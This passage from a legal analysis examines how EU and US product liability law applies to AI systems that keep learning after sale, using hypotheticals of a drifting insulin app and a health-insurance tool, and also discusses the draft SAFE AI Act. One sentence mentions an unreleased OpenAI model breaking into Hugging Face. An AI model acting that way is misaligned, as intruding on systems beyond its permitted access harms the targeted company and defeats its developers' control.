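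A directive works through national laws, which member states have to pass by December 9. In late summer, Reed Smith found that three of the 27 member states (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had finished, twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), which brings the total to at least four. It may be higher, since Slovakia and the Netherlands were also close. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria's government had still not sent parliament a bill as of December 4.

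If a country misses the deadline, someone hurt there can't normally use the directive directly against a company. The court would have to apply the old national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as the wording allows.

### An insulin app that learned to warn too late

The woman with diabetes whose app learned from her dismissed warnings would have a strong case under the new rules. Suppose the app originally warned her when her blood sugar fell to 70 milligrams per decilitre, and each night of learning lowered that level by 0.15. After 80 nights, it warns her at 58. If her blood sugar falls by 0.3 a minute, the warning now comes

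(70 − 58) / 0.3 = 40 minutes

later than it would have at first. One night that is too late, and she has a seizure and breaks her arm.

The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The app is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. A court must consider how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm, so it wouldn't help the company to argue that nobody programmed the app to wait until 58.

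The company had a stronger defence under the 1985 rules. A manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, and this app worked properly on its first day. The new directive keeps that defence in general but removes it for defects that come from software, a lack of safety updates or a substantial modification, if these are within the "manufacturer's control". The preamble specifically mentions machine-learning algorithms. A manufacturer has control if it makes or consents to a change, or if it can supply updates. Most apps and cloud services therefore stay within the manufacturer's control for as long as it supports them.

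The company could still argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. This "development risk" defence depends on the best knowledge available to anyone, not on what the company knew. If the product stays within the company's control, knowledge gained after the sale also counts. The defence would be hard to make here, because simulating a user who keeps dismissing warnings isn't difficult. According to Reed Smith, Finland doesn't allow the defence.

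A court could also reduce the compensation if the woman was partly at fault. But it is easy to foresee that people will dismiss an alarm at three in the morning, and she may not have known that the app was learning from it.

### When learning creates a new product

For a high-risk AI system, the directive uses the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification. If safety law has no such test for a product, the directive supplies one much like the Blue Guide's. According to the preamble, continuous learning can amount to a substantial modification. The changed system then counts as reaching the market again when "that modification is actually made".

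Whether learning counts as a substantial modification affects how long people can claim. Under the directive, an injured person has three years to sue after finding out about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but smaller updates don't. If the app went on sale in January 2027, claims would normally end in January 2037. If learning had turned it into a new product in June 2031, claims over the changed app could continue until June 2041. Someone would have to decide on which night the app became a new product, and the directive gives no method for deciding this when a system changes slightly every night.

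The same rule might bring older products under the new directive. An app first sold in 2025 falls under the 1985 rules, but if it learns so much that it counts as a new product in 2028, there is a good argument that the new rules apply from then on.

Learning that stays within a provider's pre-determined plan isn't a substantial modification under the AI Act, so it wouldn't restart the ten-year period. The provider is still liable for defects in software within its control, whether or not the change was substantial.

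Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service, can also become liable. The directive treats them as a manufacturer, much as Article 25 of the AI Act makes them the provider. A private clinic could be liable this way if it copied the app to its own servers, removed the limits on learning and gave the result to patients. It would avoid liability if it proved that the defect was in a part its changes hadn't affected. That is harder to prove for a retrained model than for an old machine with a new motor, because training can alter the whole model. The woman couldn't become a manufacturer this way, because she used the app privately and didn't supply it to anyone.

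The clinic and the original company may disagree about whether the company consented to the changes. According to the preamble, a manufacturer doesn't consent to someone adding a component just by making it technically possible or failing to forbid it. By analogy, a company that ships an app with learning switched on has consented to the learning, but one that merely failed to prevent retraining probably hasn't.

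If both are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either, and the two liable parties can then divide the cost. Neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the patient.

### The altered-product defence in the United States

American product liability law differs between states, but many started from section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1965. Section 402A makes a seller liable for a dangerously defective product if it "is expected to and does reach the user or consumer without substantial change". Courts developed this condition into a defence for manufacturers whose products someone altered after the sale.

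New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). Reed-Prentice had sold a plastic-moulding machine with a safety gate that kept hands away from the moulds. The factory that bought it cut a hole in the gate to suit its work. The moulds crushed a 17-year-old worker's hand when it went through the hole. The court held that a manufacturer isn't responsible when a customer destroys a key safety feature, however foreseeable the change was.

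New Jersey's highest court had taken a different approach two years earlier, in *Cepeda v. Cumberland Engineering*. A worker lost four fingers in a machine that cut plastic into pellets after someone removed its guard. The court held that the design could still be defective if the manufacturer should have foreseen that people would run the machine without the guard. A switch that stopped the machine whenever the guard was off could have prevented the injury.

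Courts that follow this approach ask whether a reasonable manufacturer would have expected the change, whether a safer design was practical, and whether the change or an original flaw caused the injury. Arizona's statute allows the defence only if the alteration was not reasonably foreseeable.

Even New York has limited its rule. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the court let a claim over a forklift with a removable overhead guard continue, because the manufacturer might have deliberately built the forklift to work without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), it held that a manufacturer may have to warn people about the danger of altering a product even if the manufacturer isn't liable for the design.

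As of early December 2026, no published decision appears to have applied the defence to a system that changed by learning. American courts are still working out when software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app go ahead, but that ruling concerned the app's design.

The maker of the insulin app would probably lose this argument in New Jersey, because it built the app to learn and so plainly expected it to change. In New York, it could cite *Robinson*, since the change weakened a key safety feature. But Reed-Prentice's customer cut the hole after the machine had left the manufacturer, whereas the app's maker ran the learning itself. *Lopez* also suggests that a manufacturer can't easily rely on a change it designed the product to allow. The defence would be much stronger if a customer had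 copied the weights and retrained the copy without the maker's help.

### What the SAFE AI Act would add

Congress may create a separate route to compensation. On November 19, 2026, three members of the House published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, with civil penalties for violations (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

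This could cover an event like the break-in at Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model. The EU directive wouldn't help Hugging Face, because it compensates people, not companies, and doesn't hold a manufacturer liable for a product it hasn't put on the market or into service.

For learning systems, the bill's effect depends largely on whether a developer's "models" include copies that a customer's use has changed. If they do, a developer might have to pay even where state law would let it use the alteration as a defense. Otherwise, the bill would leave the hardest cases to the states. Representative Lori Trahan's narrower proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

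### The insurance agent whose model learned to discriminate

Wilf-Townsend asks who should be liable when several parties contribute to a harmful change. In the example, a developer takes effective precautions to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software firm retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent then uses the tool for some time and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate, for instance by recommending higher prices for Black customers.

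Product liability would hardly help those customers. The EU directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of private data. It doesn't cover discrimination or financial loss by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money. American courts also generally reject product liability claims for purely financial loss.

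The customers would therefore have to rely on discrimination law, which mainly applies to whoever treated them unfairly, not to whoever made the tool. The EU's race equality directive of 2000 covers services offered to the public, including insurance. If a customer presents facts that suggest discrimination, such as different prices for otherwise similar people, the business has to prove that it didn't discriminate. The customer doesn't have to prove intent. In the example, the insurer or the agent would normally pay, and could try to recover the money from the software firm under their contract.

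In the United States, the result depends more on the state and the kind of insurance. A federal law from 1866 bans racial discrimination in contracts, but the customer has to prove intent, which is difficult if the agent never meant to discriminate. State insurance laws often ban unfair discrimination in pricing, and Colorado adopted a law in 2021 aimed at insurers' algorithms. But regulators do much of the enforcement, so customers don't necessarily get compensation when an insurer breaks these laws.

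The software firm might also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue a vendor of hiring software on the theory that the vendor had acted as the employers' agent. That case was about employment law, and a court might not apply the same reasoning to insurance.

The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for claimants to prove that someone's fault had caused harm through an AI system, including in discrimination cases, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are split over bringing the directive back.

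Product liability would matter if the same chain of changes caused an injury. Suppose the tool handles health insurance, and an agent's use teaches it to put requests from one district at the back of the queue. A man with an infected foot waits three weeks for approval and loses his leg. Assuming that the court treats the tool as a defective product, the likely results are:

| Who changed the model | EU directive | US product liability |
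|---|---|---|
| Developer, which supplied a sound model | Probably not liable if it has no control over the retrained copy; less safe if it hosts and updates that copy | Has a good alteration defence, because the software firm retrained the model |
| Software firm, which built the tool and runs its learning | Probably liable, even though the defect arose after the sale | Has a weak alteration defence, because it designed the tool to change |
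| Agent, whose use taught the tool | Not liable as a manufacturer just for using it | Usually not liable for the product, but may be liable for carelessness |

Wilf-Townsend worries more broadly that continual learning gives users control over models they don't know how to test. The EU directive reduces this problem where the software firm can still update the tool, because the firm then stays liable. If the agent kept a separate copy that the firm could no longer update, the firm could use the "defect arose later" defence again. The man might then have nobody to sue except an agent who knew very little about AI.

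### Finding the update that caused the harm

Suppose the health insurance tool had changed every night for 128 nights before it delayed the man's request. If the software firm kept every version, it could test the request on version 64. If that version handled it properly, the fault came later, and the firm would try version 96 next. Each test halves the number of versions that could be the first faulty one, so the firm would find it in seven tests, because 2⁷ = 128.

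Tracing the harm to one update works only if the fault appeared at one point and stayed. In the insulin app, 80 small changes each moved the warning level by the same amount, so no single update caused the seizure. It makes more sense to compare the app on the night of the seizure with the original and ask whether the original would have warned her in time.

Language models bring a further difficulty, because their answers vary by chance. Suppose investigators repeat a request thousands of times, and the old version makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of its answers while the changed version does so in 3%. The change then accounts for

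(3 − 1) / 3 ≈ 67%

of the changed version's mistakes, so it probably caused the one that hurt somebody. If the changed version made the mistake in only 1.5% of its answers, the share would be 33%, and the old fault would be the likelier cause.

For these tests, investigators need more than a record of the conversation. They also need the exact weights in use at the time, any stored memories the system read, and its instructions and settings. To trace the fault to its source, they need the data behind each update and the results of tests run before that update was released.

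In the EU, the man has to prove that the tool was defective, that he suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. He doesn't have to identify the faulty update. The software firm is liable for every update within its control, so which one caused the defect matters mainly when the companies divide the cost. It matters more in the United States, where a manufacturer can avoid liability if someone else's alteration caused the injury.

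The directive also helps claimants prove their case. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in a form that is easy to understand. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. According to the preamble, failing to build in legally required logging counts as breaking such a rule.

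If the case is still too complex to prove, the claimant may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of this complexity, and claimants don't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed easier conditions for claimants in complex cases, and that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

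These rules help less if the evidence no longer exists. A company must disclose only the evidence it has, which excludes any version it deleted. The AI Act will require logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but an injured person has three years to sue. This logging requirement doesn't apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028, so until then the lack of such logs won't trigger the presumption. Deleting old versions is also a risk for the company, because it may need them to show that its product worked properly.

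When each user's copy of a system learns separately, it is harder for one victim to rely on another's case. Under the directive, a court can find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. But if two copies of an app have learned from different people for a year, the company could argue that they no longer belong to the same series.

### Can liability replace re-testing?

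If companies had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would have a reason to re-test without any rule telling them to. Suppose re-testing costs €200,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a €50 million accident from 2% to 1%. On average, it saves the company

0.01 × €50 million = €500,000

a year in compensation, so it is worth doing. The company also knows its product better than a regulator does, so it could test after the updates that worry it most instead of on a fixed date.

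This reasoning fails if the company can't pay the full damages, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. A start-up with assets of €5 million can't lose more than that, so the same tests save it only €50,000 a year but cost four times as much. The tests also cost a rich company more than they save it if only one victim in ten finds out what happened and sues. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), a standard economic analysis of the choice between the two, treats both problems as reasons for safety regulation.

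Many people harmed by learning systems will probably never find out that they were harmed. Wilf-Townsend also points out that users who deliberately make a model dangerous may be hard to detect or unable to pay.

Almost no company could fully compensate the victims of the catastrophes that developers' safety frameworks cover. Money can't undo deaths, and the company might go bankrupt long before it had paid everyone. The EU directive forbids caps on compensation, but a company still can't pay more than it has. The directive also allows member states to set up funds for victims of insolvent manufacturers, but doesn't require them to.

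Compulsory insurance would help with harms that are large but not catastrophic. An insurer could refuse to renew a policy until the company had re-tested the system. But the directive doesn't require manufacturers to buy insurance, and insurers have little past data for pricing cover on a product that changes every night.

Companies may also worry that a claimant could later obtain a test report showing they knew about a fault. The directive reduces this problem because companies usually can't avoid liability by arguing that they didn't know about it. Recalling a product or releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective, so companies have less reason to delay a repair.

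Worse, the rule on control could let a vendor limit its liability by handing over a copy that learns and giving up the ability to update it. The customer would then have a changing product that the vendor couldn't repair. Many customers would refuse this, but some might accept it for a lower price.

Mandatory re-testing makes liability work better because it produces records that an injured person can use and catches some faults before anyone is hurt. Liability also helps with faults that the required tests miss. Under the EU directive, a company that passed every test still has to pay if its product was defective, unless complying with the law caused the defect. The company therefore has a reason to keep looking for faults after passing.
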